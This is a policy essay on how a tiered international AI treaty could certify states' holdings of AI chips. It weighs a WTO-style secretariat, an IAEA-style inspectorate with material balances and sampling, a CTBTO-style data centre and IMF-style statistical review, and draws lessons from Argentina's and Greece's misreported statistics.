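An AI treaty could easily repeat the mistakes of Article 27.6. Scher and colleagues define AI chips to include hardware that was designed for other uses but could be effectively repurposed for AI, and they say an annex would have to make the definition more precise. Suppose a secretariat arrived at 970,000 H100-equivalents for State A without such hardware and 1,040,000 with it. If the staff could only publish both totals, State A would pick the lower one. The treaty would have to either let somebody decide whether such hardware counts or define it completely, and a complete definition is unlikely to last as chips change.

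### The technical body in the draft AI agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives such questions to its technical body, which has far more power than the WTO's secretariat. A Director-General runs the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, appoints the Director-General and can recall them.

The technical body would regulate as well as keep records. Parties would have to give it 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even inside their own borders, and wait for its approval. It could tell a party to gather its chips into fewer sites and pause a training run that showed worrying results. If it judged that its methods could not show what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

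It could also change the rules it applies. The Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions and, if waiting would pose a security risk, can immediately change some limits, including the training thresholds and the size at which a cluster of chips falls under the agreement. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them.

Scher and colleagues want to stop a dangerous training run before it finishes. The emergency power makes sense for that purpose, but it would be an odd way to set a state's tier. If the Director-General lowered the threshold to 800,000, State A would enter the upper tier immediately and might leave it thirty days later, before anyone had drafted a licence or booked an inspection. It would also be hard to persuade State A that the change merely applied a formula. A tiered treaty should let the secretariat update the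 list of chips and their conversion factors by a published method, but leave the threshold to the members.

The veto is a bigger obstacle. Under the draft, each member of the Executive Council can block any decision of the technical body. If certification counted as such a decision, the United States or China could veto its own move to a higher tier. Reclassification would then be automatic for every state except the two that matter most. A tiered treaty that borrowed this structure would have to exempt certified figures from the veto.

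### Correct arithmetic on a false figure

The main objection to a secretariat is that a correct calculation on a false input gives a false result. Suppose State A holds 1,010,000 H100-equivalents and declares 820,000. The staff convert the declared chips and apply the ownership rule correctly, then place State A in the lower tier. A rival that doubts the total now has to challenge a figure certified under the treaty, which is harder than challenging a government's own claim.

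The WTO formula is less exposed to this problem because the income figures come through the World Bank and serve many other purposes. *The World Bank's Classification of Countries by Income*, by Fantom and Serajuddin, describes how the Bank itself uses income per head to sort countries into groups. A government that understated its income to keep its export subsidies would distort a number that lenders and investors also use.

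No such official series exists for chip totals. A national total in H100-equivalents would exist mainly for the treaty, so a state would have few other reasons to get it right. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. If the treaty named the states' own declarations as its data source, a secretariat would make those declarations look more reliable without adding any evidence.

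The better of supporters' two replies is that a formula leaves less room to cheat. A state that calculates its own total can lower it from 1,010,000 to 820,000 by choosing a generous conversion factor or a narrow definition of ownership, then defend the choice as a matter of opinion. If the treaty fixes those choices, the state has to misstate a fact about particular chips at a particular site to get the lower figure. Such a statement can later be shown to be false, and the state cannot defend it as a disagreement over method.

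They can also point out that the formula doesn't have to rely on unchecked declarations. The members can name any source they trust, and a substitute in case it fails. The WTO's *Procedures for Extensions under Article 27.4 for Certain Developing Country Members* (2001) did this for the temporary exemption mentioned above. To qualify, a country needed a share of world merchandise exports of no more than 0.10 percent, as calculated by the secretariat, and a total national income of no more than $20 billion, as calculated by the World Bank. Where the Bank published no income figure, the committee would consider other suitable sources. The ozone treaty's secretariat can even classify a country temporarily. In an AI treaty, the named source could be declarations that inspectors had checked.

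That reply is sound, but it means that the secretariat needs somebody else to establish the facts. Its staff can check some of the data from their desks by asking why State A's stock rose by less than its recorded purchases, or why a site with 40,000 chips last year has none now. These questions will catch mistakes and clumsy lies. But if State A leaves the same warehouse out of its inventory, its purchases and its list of sites, the entries will be consistent, and the secretariat has no inspectors to send there.

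## The case for an independent inspectorate modelled on nuclear safeguards

An inspectorate could send someone to the warehouse and compare State A's declaration with evidence that State A did not supply. Its supporters usually have the IAEA in mind as a model. In 2025, besides sending inspectors, the agency kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

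The argument for copying the nuclear safeguards model is that a figure with legal consequences should be checked by someone who has no stake in the result and can inspect on site.

### How IAEA analysts reach a conclusion

IAEA analysts have three streams of information about each state. The first is the state's own reports, and the second is what the agency learns from its inspections, cameras, seals and laboratory samples. The third comes from outside sources, including news, scientific papers, trade statistics, satellite images and other governments. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the first two streams supply the great majority of the information.

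The analysts then look for discrepancies between the streams. If a plant's books list 200 fuel assemblies, the state's report should list the same 200, inspectors should find them in the storage pond, and trade records should not suggest that the state bought 240. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, credits the system's success to this overlap between streams.

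For material that comes in separate pieces, the operator first counts everything on site and makes an itemised list. The state sends the agency a matching report with the type, quantity, form and location of the material. Inspectors reconcile the two documents and then check the physical items. The chip inventory in a state's declaration would serve the same purpose as the itemised list.

A state evaluation group puts all this together for each country. *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, describes what happens next. The group writes a report, the director of the relevant division approves its findings, and a departmental committee turns them into a recommendation. The IAEA's Director General considers the recommendation and reports a conclusion on each state to the Board of Governors once a year.

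The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that the wording of a conclusion depends on what the state has agreed to. Under an ordinary comprehensive agreement, the most the agency can conclude is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Some states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. For these states, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities if its analysts have finished their evaluation and found no sign of undeclared material or work.

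This distinction grew out of a failure in Iraq. Before 1991 the agency concentrated on the material and facilities that states declared, and Iraq also had undeclared material and facilities. In February 1992 the board confirmed that the agency must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved the model for the Additional Protocol. Completeness has been slow to establish. According to a 2026 statement by the EU to the board, the agency has drawn the stronger conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63 that have the protocol in force.

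From its first year, an AI treaty would depend on declarations being complete, because State A's declaration could be correct about every chip it lists and still leave out a warehouse that would change the state's tier.

To find undeclared work, IAEA analysts map the technical routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, and aim to detect steps along each. Hibbs and colleagues give the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret site, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor and extract plutonium at a second secret site. Inspectors can watch the two declared facilities, while environmental samples and open sources may reveal the hidden steps. The analysts do not judge whether the state intends to do any of this.

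The same exercise for chips would be fairly short. State A could smuggle chips in, make them in an unreported factory, move them out of a declared site, or report working chips as scrapped. Each route involves something that somebody might notice, such as a factory's orders for specialised memory or a missing receipt from a scrap dealer.

The IAEA reports that it found no indication of diversion, whereas a chip inspectorate would have to certify a figure.

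### The chip balance

The central calculation in nuclear accounting is the material balance. Written out in words, the formula given by the US Department of Energy is

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory.

The chip balance has the same form:

gap = (opening stock + receipts − shipments out − retirements) − declared closing stock.

In the earlier example, State A's own entries added up to 820,000. Suppose instead that inspectors have established an opening stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents, receipts of 480,000, shipments out of 30,000 and retirements of 20,000. State A still declares 820,000. Then

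gap = (500,000 + 480,000 − 30,000 − 20,000) − 820,000 = 930,000 − 820,000 = 110,000.

The significance of that gap depends on how accurate the entries are. Analysts estimate a standard error for each one, which is the typical size of its chance error, and combine them. If the opening stock has a standard error of 24,000, the receipts have one of 32,000, the two errors are independent and the other entries are exact, then

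standard error of the gap = √(24,000² + 32,000²) = 40,000.

State A's gap is therefore 110,000 ÷ 40,000 = 2.75 standard errors. The IAEA's glossary describes limits of two or three standard errors around zero, depending on how many false alarms the analysts will tolerate. State A's gap exceeds the two-error limit but not the three-error limit.

The table shows the consequences of the choice for a treaty with 190 members, assuming that they all have the same standard error as State A and that the errors are normally distributed. A false alarm occurs when an honest state's gap exceeds the limit by chance, in either direction.

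| Limit, in standard errors | Gap needed | State A's 110,000 | False alarms a year | Chance of catching 100,000 hidden chips | Chance of catching 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80,000 | Significant | About 9 | 69% | Over 99% |
| 2.58 | 103,000 | Significant | About 2 | 47% | 98% |
| 3 | 120,000 | Not significant | One every two years | 31% | 96% |

The middle row corresponds to a false-alarm probability of 1 percent, the glossary's example of a typical choice. The last column is the earlier case of a state that has 1,010,000 and declares 820,000, which any of the three limits would probably expose. The limit matters for smaller lies, and a state just over the threshold needs only a small one. Members should fix the limit in the treaty, because once State A has a gap of 110,000, it will argue for three standard errors and its rivals will argue for two.

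The IAEA applies this statistical test only to bulk material, such as powders, liquids and gases, which nobody can measure perfectly. Where inspectors count separate items, the glossary's rule is that the gap should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. Chips are separate items, which makes them easier to account for. With a complete register of serial numbers, 110,000 missing H100-equivalents would need explaining whatever the standard error.

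An error of 40,000 arises only if someone had to estimate an entry, most likely the receipts, whose reliability depends on the records of sellers and customs offices. Errors of that kind may not be random. If a supplier's books assign to State A chips that a reseller sent elsewhere, analysts who go back to the same books will repeat the mistake. Under a bell curve, the odds that chance alone would produce a gap as large as State A's, in either direction, are about 1 in 170. Those odds would be a poor basis for an accusation because they don't account for misrecorded resales.

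### What State A's gap would show

The analysts could conclude that State A's declaration is inconsistent with the other entries and that State A owes them an explanation. The IAEA treats a significant inventory difference as a possible anomaly, and its analysts follow up with the state before drawing a conclusion.

Inspectors could not conclude that State A is hiding 110,000 H100-equivalents. A supplier may have recorded a sale in December for chips that arrived in January. A company may have sold old servers abroad without filing the form, or scrapped them. Each explanation would leave a trace in delivery notes, export papers or scrap records, so the inspectors would ask for those next.

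They also could not conclude that State A belongs in the upper tier, because the expected stock of 930,000 is still 70,000 below the threshold. If the closing count is exact and all the error lies in the expected figure, two standard errors either way give a range from 850,000 to 1,010,000. State A is probably below the threshold but might be above it. The balance gives reason to doubt the declaration, but it doesn't provide a figure that would change State A's duties.

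A treaty could therefore let a significant gap trigger an inspection automatically, and base a state's tier on what the inspectors count. Reclassifying State A on the gap alone would punish it for a supplier's bookkeeping errors.

State A could also close the gap by overreporting retirements. If it reported 130,000 instead of 20,000, its expected stock would fall to 820,000, matching the number of chips counted. The IAEA's glossary uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as discards and losses, that an operator can adjust to get the desired figure for material unaccounted for (MUF). To prevent this, inspectors would have to see the dead chips. Scher and colleagues propose a rule that would address the problem by counting a chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

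Even a gap of zero would not rule out chips that State A smuggled in or made in secret, since they appear in neither the receipts nor the closing stock.

### Checking the chips on the list

Inspectors would not need to open every server. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items on the list, β is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud, and D is the smallest number of false items that would hide the amount in question.

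Suppose a data centre lists 10,000 servers, each with eight chips that count as half an H100. In 500 of them the chips are really H100s, which hides 2,000 H100-equivalents. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false server, the inspectors need

n = 10,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/500)) = 46 servers.

They need 14 for an even chance. The calculation assumes that an inspector who opens a false server will recognise it, which seems reasonable if the chips carry readable markings and the inspector can run a speed test. Two people could probably do the job in a few days.

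Sampling works because the inspectors choose at random from the list, so it can't detect a server that isn't on the list. Before a visit, State A could also truck some of a site's servers to a site that inspectors had already seen. The IAEA has a related problem with states that might lend material between plants so that inspectors count it twice. It can inspect several plants at the same time, or arrive at short notice on a random date. Both methods would make moving servers riskier.

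### Which nuclear tools would carry over

Krawec lists 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states, sorts them by the three streams of information, and looks for an AI equivalent of each for both computing power and model development. She then judges feasibility by how complex the tool would be to build, whether several countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing and able to use it, and whether it could start within about a year. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

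Of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, she gives the highest rating to a version of the IAEA's open-source database adapted for AI. The IAEA's software searches the web for nuclear keywords, adds new items twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and ranks them by likely relevance. Analysts confirm or discard each entry, which takes them five minutes to an hour a day. The AI version could collect company announcements, research papers, patents and information on hardware shipments. Krawec rates it high because independent researchers could build it without the consent of any state or developer.

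Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States already send the IAEA more trade data than their agreements require, and AI developers already publish some information about their models, but a developer can stop at any time.

Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating. These would be confidential lists of all the equipment in a data centre, including chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling. She considers the idea sound, but no central body exists to compel companies to file such lists.

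Her ratings reflect what someone could start now. If a treaty had already created an inspectorate, the reason for rating inventories low would disappear, and they would be the most useful of the three because only they yield a national total. An open-source database would still give inspectors leads. For example, a local news report about a large new substation beside a building that State A never declared would be a good reason to ask for a visit. The wider inventory could also help, since inspectors could ask why a site with cooling for 20,000 servers lists only 12,000.

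### A monitoring network with inspectors behind it

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) proposes relying on continuous monitoring first and inspectors second. It starts from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with many members, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival state.

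They conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate. They would model the organisation on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and its technical system on the network that detects nuclear tests. The first layer of verification would collect data on power grids, semiconductor exports and the use of cloud services, along with measurements that operators volunteer. The second would be on-site inspections, prompted by an anomaly or a member's request, plus routine visits to the most important facilities.

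Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want anomalies in the computing data to trigger inspections automatically. Under existing treaties, a state usually has to accuse another before a challenge inspection can happen, and they observe that no state does so when a great power backs the suspect. In State A's case, a gap above 80,000 could trigger an inspection without any government requesting one.

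The database supports the proposal less strongly than its authors suggest. It records what treaties provide for, and a common arrangement may not be effective. Even treaties with many members used something other than institutional inspectors slightly more than half the time. I find the argument for automatic triggers stronger than the argument from how often treaties use such inspectors, because automatic triggers address a known reason why inspections fail to happen.

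Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three weaknesses in the comparison with arms control. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision.

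A treaty that classifies states by national compute holdings largely avoids the first weakness, because a chip counts toward the total regardless of what it is computing. The second weakness also matters less, because counting servers and auditing delivery records requires technicians and accountants more than designers of frontier models. The third remains, because inspectors need a conversion factor for every new type of chip and a way to recognise it.

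### A body that supplies data and leaves the judgement to states

The nuclear test ban has a technical body that supplies data and leaves the conclusions to governments. Its monitoring stations record tremors in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive traces, and send the results to an International Data Centre in Vienna. CTBTO (2025), the organisation that runs the centre, describes its mission as supporting states in their own responsibility for verification by providing data and products. Each government decides for itself whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb.

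An AI data centre on this pattern would publish State A's declaration of 820,000, the expected stock of 930,000 and the standard error of 40,000, without drawing a conclusion from them. Its staff would never have to accuse a powerful member of lying, which might make the body easier to create and harder to bully. Governments with good intelligence services could combine the published data with what they already know.

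Automatic reclassification requires a final decision on which figure counts, and the arrangement doesn't provide one. Governments can disagree about a tremor, but State A can be in only one tier at a time. If thirty members believe the declaration and forty believe the expected stock, someone still has to choose between the two figures. The treaty could specify in advance which figure to use, such as the latest count by inspectors, but it would then need inspectors and would again look much like the IAEA system.

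### Chips that are hard to find and quick to age

Nuclear material is radioactive, and inspectors can find microscopic traces of it on a surface long after it has gone, but chips leave no such residue. A running data centre can still be detected because it needs power and cooling. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 110,000 of them would use about 77 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from anyone with access to grid data. Chips in unopened crates use no power, so inspectors would have to find them through purchase records, informants or luck. The nuclear model does not solve this problem.

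Chips are also easy to move. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with small containers, so they use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has opened a container or removed something while they were away. Seals would work well for stored chips but less well in a working data centre, where technicians often replace faulty parts and inspectors would learn very little from a seal that is broken every week. Cameras at the loading doors might work better there.

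The rapid ageing of chips makes the balance more sensitive to errors. In State A's example, one year's receipts of 480,000 nearly equal the opening stock, so a 10 percent error in the receipts shifts the expected total by 48,000. A country whose uranium stock changes slowly has no comparable problem. But ageing also limits the effect of missing a warehouse. If the national stock keeps growing and new chips keep getting faster, hidden chips make up a smaller share of the total each year, so a state would have to keep smuggling chips to sustain the violation.

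### Access and the time it takes to build an inspectorate

Governments may object to inspectors in their data centres. The IAEA handles similar objections at nuclear sites through managed access, in which the state and the agency agree in advance how inspectors can do their work without seeing sensitive information. An inspector counting servers would not need to see the models running on them, but the inspectorate would still need a way to protect the counts themselves.

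An inspectorate of this kind does not help if the state refuses to cooperate. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in June that Iran had not told the IAEA how much of its enriched uranium had survived American and Israeli attacks, or where it was. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent before the conflict but, despite decades of safeguards, had no figure for what remained. An Iranian deputy minister said that there were no plans to allow inspections. Two days later, the IAEA's Director General said that the interim accord between the United States and Iran required them.

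Inspections at least make a refusal of access visible. IAEA rules treat a denial of access as a possible anomaly, so a state cannot keep inspectors out and also receive a clean conclusion. But the resulting dispute may last a very long time. SANA's *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (2026) reported in September that the agency had finally taken Syria's non-compliance off its agenda.

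The nuclear precedent is also weakest for the countries that matter most to an AI treaty. The United States and China are among the five nuclear-weapon states in the non-proliferation treaty, which have only voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA. Under these agreements, the IAEA draws conclusions only about selected facilities, not about the country's nuclear material as a whole. An AI treaty that copied this feature would inspect every state thoroughly except those most likely to be in the upper tier.

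Supporters can point to a different precedent for great powers, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under the treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite this arrangement to illustrate how two rivals can inspect each other. Governments have thus accepted foreign inspectors at the gates of military plants when they gained the same right in return. The United States and China might accept each other's inspectors, or a joint team, more readily than those of an international body.

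The last difficulty is time, since a chip inspectorate that took nineteen years to build would miss several generations of hardware. The test ban organisation took that long to go from its first certified stations in 2000 to 300 in 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. By November 2025 it had 307 of the planned 337, as Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reported, and the treaty still needed nine ratifications to enter into force.

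But most of those stations were in place long before the network was nearly complete, and a few sites with difficult logistics or politics caused the delays at the end. An AI inspectorate could likewise begin with the largest data centres. Richardson and colleagues studied 775 projects outside the United States, which is fewer than the number of sites the IAEA already covers. To start counting servers, inspectors would need a right of entry, a list of sites and a set of conversion factors, but no worldwide network of instruments. The members could agree on the entry right, the list and the factors while the treaty was still waiting for ratifications.

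## The case for statistical surveillance modelled on the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments and reviews their economies. Member governments compile their own economic statistics, and IMF staff examine their methods. An AI treaty could certify chip totals in the same way, by reviewing how a state counts its chips instead of recounting them.

In State A's case, reviewers would spend a couple of weeks with the office that produced the figure of 820,000. They would ask how it collected counts from cloud companies, what it did about companies that didn't answer, and whether the total is consistent with the country's chip imports and electricity use. If they found the method sound, they would accept the figure without inspecting any servers.

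Statistical surveillance would cost less than an inspectorate, and no foreigner would have to enter a data centre. Supporters can also argue that many errors arise from the method used to compile the data. If State A's statisticians count rented chips twice, the total will be wrong every year, and an inspector who recounts the servers in one building will not notice.

### The duty to supply data

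Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's founding treaty obliges every member to supply certain national data, including its foreign exchange holdings, trade, national income and prices. The IMF's *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026), a guidance note for staff, explains how the duty works, and several of its rules would suit a chip treaty. National laws, even those on national security, do not excuse a member from reporting. A member need not give details that would disclose the affairs of individual companies. If it has no final figure, it must send its best provisional one.

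Members with systemically important financial sectors have to report five extra items. A member that newly enters this group has one to three years from the date the IMF identifies it to start reporting them, depending on the item. India wanted a similar adjustment period when it lost its WTO exemption.

The duty has a large exception for members that lack the capacity to produce the data, and the IMF gives them the benefit of any doubt. This is fair to a poor country with a small statistics office, but State A could also invoke it by pleading that its law gives it no power to question cloud companies about their customers. An AI treaty should probably limit the exception to states far below the threshold.

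When IMF staff doubt a figure, they have four months to settle the matter with the government, then six months for missions and higher-level contacts. The Managing Director, who heads the IMF, then has two months to send a letter giving the member at least a month to respond. The Executive Board, which represents the members, must consider the resulting report within 90 days. A ruling would take about 16 months, and longer in a complex case. In that time, State A would go from 820,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.2 million at its earlier growth rate of 34 percent a year.

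A member found in breach gets a deadline to correct the breach. If it misses the deadline, the board can censure it and later bar it from loans. After another six months the IMF can suspend the member's voting rights, and six months after that it can start proceedings to expel the member.

Under IMF rules, a member can end a case over a missing figure by sending it late, but it can't end a case over a false figure by correcting it, unless it lacked the capacity to get the figure right. An AI treaty should copy this rule. Otherwise State A could declare 820,000, wait to see whether anyone objected, and correct the figure without penalty.

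### Publication standards and quality reviews

The IMF also runs tiered, voluntary standards for publishing statistics. It created the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) in 1996 for countries that borrow on international markets or want to. It added a simpler system for other countries in 1997 and a stricter one, SDDS Plus, for systemically important economies in 2012. Mauritius recently became the 32nd country in the top tier, according to Channel Africa's *Mauritius becomes first African country to adopt IMF's highest data transparency standard*.

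The IMF's *Summing Up by the Acting Chairman* (1996) sets out the rules of the SDDS, which the board has since amended. Subscribers publish quarterly GDP within a quarter of the end of the period covered, monthly consumer prices within a month, and monthly official reserves within a week. They announce release dates in advance, which makes it harder for a minister to hold back an awkward number until after an election. They release the figures to all the public at the same time and disclose which parts of government see them early. They also give notice of major changes in method.

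Under the SDDS, however, the subscriber remains responsible for the accuracy of its figures. IMF staff monitor whether the data are published, complete and on time. A subscriber that persistently fails to publish a quarterly series faces a public note after about 15 months, and the board takes up the case a year later. The worst outcome is removal from the IMF's data standards website.

Countries subscribe anyway, partly because lenders pay attention. In 2003, IMF staff saw growing evidence that subscription improved access to capital markets. A state that publishes its chip total gets no comparable reward, so the treaty would have to provide one, such as fewer export checks on subscribers' chip purchases.

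The IMF's *Data Quality Assessment Framework* begins with prerequisites, such as a legal power to collect data and enough staff to process it. It then covers five dimensions: integrity, sound methods, accuracy, serviceability (whether the data are timely, consistent and revised on a known schedule) and accessibility. Each dimension has indicators that a reviewer can check, such as whether the statistical office investigates discrepancies and whether its figures agree with other sources.

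A team of experts works through these indicators with officials for about two weeks, and the resulting report includes the government's response. The IMF had published about 100 such reports by 2006. Its teams come only at a government's invitation, so a treaty that attached duties to the result would have to make the visits compulsory.

### How the IMF grades a country's data

IMF staff review most members' economies every year, and they now grade the data in their reports. An A means the data are adequate for the staff's analysis, and a B means they are broadly adequate. A C means shortcomings in the data somewhat hamper the analysis, and a D means they significantly hamper it. Staff fill in a questionnaire, a template scores the answers from 1 (for A) to 4 (for D), and the median score becomes the grade for each kind of statistics. Staff can override the median if they explain why.

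The IMF's *Bangladesh 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) contains these grades, among others:

| Statistics | Coverage | Frequency and timeliness | Grade for the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| National accounts | B | C | C |
| Prices | C | A | B |
| Government finance | B | C | B |
| External sector | B | A | B |
| Money and banking | B | C | B |

Bangladesh received a B overall. The median for its national accounts was also B, but staff lowered it to C because the annual GDP figure arrives eight months late. The price index got a C for its limited coverage and an A for timeliness, which gave it a median of B. A chip treaty could not let timeliness offset poor coverage in this way, because reporting a total on time does not make up for omitting a warehouse from it.

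The same report shows how much an error can matter in data graded B. Bangladesh had sharply lowered two years of export figures after finding discrepancies between recorded shipments and receipts. Largely because of this revision, its risk of debt distress rose from low to moderate. The grade measures whether the data are good enough for economic analysis, but it doesn't guarantee that a figure is on the right side of a threshold.

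The grades may also be too high. According to the IMF note, more than 85 percent of country teams had rated the data adequate or broadly adequate under the previous scale, and the IMF's evaluators thought the data deserved lower ratings. One reason was that staff worried about relations with governments. In *Do Staff Follow the Operational Guidelines on Data Provision for Fund Surveillance*, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the old grades did little to identify deficient data. The IMF introduced the four-grade scale and its written explanations in response to this criticism. But a low grade has little effect on a country at the IMF, whereas in an AI treaty it could decide whether a state's figure counts, so reviewers would face far more pressure.

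### Argentina's inflation and growth figures

In 2007 Argentina's government replaced senior staff at the national statistics agency, INDEC, and economists soon accused the agency of understating inflation. By 2012 official inflation was about 11 percent a year, while private estimates were around 25 percent. This also put the growth figures in doubt, because statisticians calculate real growth by subtracting inflation from the growth of spending. Argentina had refused the IMF's annual review since 2006, according to MercoPress' *IMF informally briefed on Argentina and on Friday will address possible censure* (2013).

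The IMF found Argentina in breach in July 2011, according to the press release that closed the case (IMF, 2016). It then gave the government 180 days from 1 February 2012 to repair both data series (IMF, 2012). On 17 September, it judged the government's progress insufficient and issued a statement of concern (IMF, 2012).

The IMF censured Argentina on 1 February 2013 and set a new deadline of 29 September (IMF, 2013). Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* reported that this was the first time the IMF had censured any member.

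Argentina missed that deadline too. The board could have moved towards barring it from loans, but in December the IMF (2013) noted that a new national price index was coming and set three further deadlines, the last in February 2015. That June the IMF (2015) found material progress but not full compliance, and extended the process by a year.

Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 after promising to improve INDEC, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina's improved inflation data passes IMF test*. By 31 August 2016, Argentina had a new price index and a revised GDP series that broadly met international standards (IMF, 2016). INDEC was also rebuilding its staff and reviewing its methods. The IMF's board still wanted to see how the index performed in practice. It lifted the censure on 9 November 2016.

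The correction came five years and four months after the finding of a breach, and almost ten years after the changes at INDEC. A state whose chip holdings grew 34 percent a year would have nearly five times as many chips after five years and four months.

Argentina's misreporting was easy to detect because shoppers in Buenos Aires could see how prices were changing. The IMF had little leverage because Argentina had paid off its IMF loans in 2006, and the board never used any penalty beyond censure. The pressure may have had some effect, since the censured government introduced the first new index in 2014. But the IMF did not close the case until eleven months after that government left office.

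### Greece's deficit figures

To adopt the euro, Greece had to meet a threshold: a budget deficit of no more than 3 percent of GDP, or close to it. It reported a 1999 deficit of under 2 percent, won approval in June 2000 and joined in 2001. In November 2004, after a change of government in Greece, the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, put the 1999 deficit at 3.4 percent. The correction came more than four years after the approval, and Greece kept the euro.

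The European Commission then asked for stronger powers to check national accounts, but member governments agreed only to a weak version. In spring 2009, Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7 percent for that year. A new government raised the estimate to 12.5 percent in October, and by November 2010 the official figure was 15.4 percent. The correction took about nineteen months and helped set off the euro area's debt crisis.

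The EU changed its rules within a year of the October announcement, and since July 2010 Eurostat has been able to examine the accounts of individual public bodies when it finds significant problems. A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for misreporting deficit or debt data. Spain received the first fine in 2015 because the region of Valencia had failed to report health spending. These changes moved the EU from reviewing methods towards auditing records, which is closer to an inspectorate's work.

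Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF statistician, took over Greece's statistics office in August 2010 and produced the deficit figure of 15.4 percent, which Eurostat accepted. Greek prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit, and the courts finally cleared him of that charge only in 2019. They did convict him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote of his office's board, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

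Statistical surveillance depends on people in Georgiou's position. If State A's chief statistician found that the true total was 1,010,000, reporting it would impose new duties on the country's largest technology companies and its army. A treaty could require each state to let its statistics office file the figure without approval from a minister or board, and to protect the staff from prosecution for an honest count. Both requirements would be hard to enforce from abroad.

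### A data standard for AI compute

The IMF's rules are specific enough to adapt. A first standard for national compute holdings might look like this:

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | H100-equivalents, with conversion factors that the treaty body publishes before the year begins |
| Counting dates | The last day of each quarter |
| Coverage | All AI chips in sets above 16 H100-equivalents, whether running, stored or broken, with separate lines for civilian, military, foreign-owned and rented chips |
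| Frequency and timeliness | Four times a year, within three months of the counting date |
| Release calendar | Dates announced a year ahead, with simultaneous release to all members |
| Early access | A list of the officials who see the total before its release |
| Revisions | One scheduled revision a year, with reasons; advance notice of any change in method, with totals under both methods |
| Documentation | A description of sources and estimates, which the state certifies as accurate every January |

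Four counts a year would reduce the year-end timing problem seen at banks, but the treaty would still need a rule for assigning a tier based on them. If State A's holdings grew at a steady rate from 610,000 to 820,000 over the year, the four quarter-end counts would average about 736,000, 10 percent below the latest one. Using the highest of the four would avoid that lag, but a state could then move down a tier only after staying below the threshold for a full year.

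The coverage rule would take the most work, because it has to deal with warehouses, resellers and companies that rent chips to each other. Economic statisticians have manuals for such problems, written over decades, but countries take years to adopt a new one. The IMF expects most countries to move to the 2025 national accounts manual only in 2029 or 2030. A compute manual would be needed sooner, so it would have to start short and be revised often.

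No official statistics come close to this standard yet. The nearest work is at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that develops many shared economic indicators. Its 2023 blueprint for national compute capacity helps governments plan how much computing power they need and describes how little of it they have measured. A 2025 OECD working paper describes a method for mapping where public cloud companies offer AI chips. The method shows where customers can rent these chips but not how many there are, and it leaves out private and military clusters. The OECD's network of national statisticians would be useful for writing the manual, though China is not an OECD member.

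### Bad methods and hidden chips

Reviewers would be good at finding a wrong conversion factor, a missing group of companies or a total that doesn't fit other data. The IMF's guidance note includes a sample table for an unnamed country whose official growth was 10.2 percent in one year, while staff estimated 3.6 percent from indicators such as energy consumption, harvests and retail sales. Reviewers could likewise check State A's total against the electricity its data centres use.

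But in the IMF's system, a staff estimate does not replace the member's figure. Reviewers can publish their own number beside the official one and mark the official one as doubtful. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, State A's 820,000 would remain the only official total during the dispute. The reviewing body would need at least the power to refuse certification, and a refusal would need a fixed legal effect.

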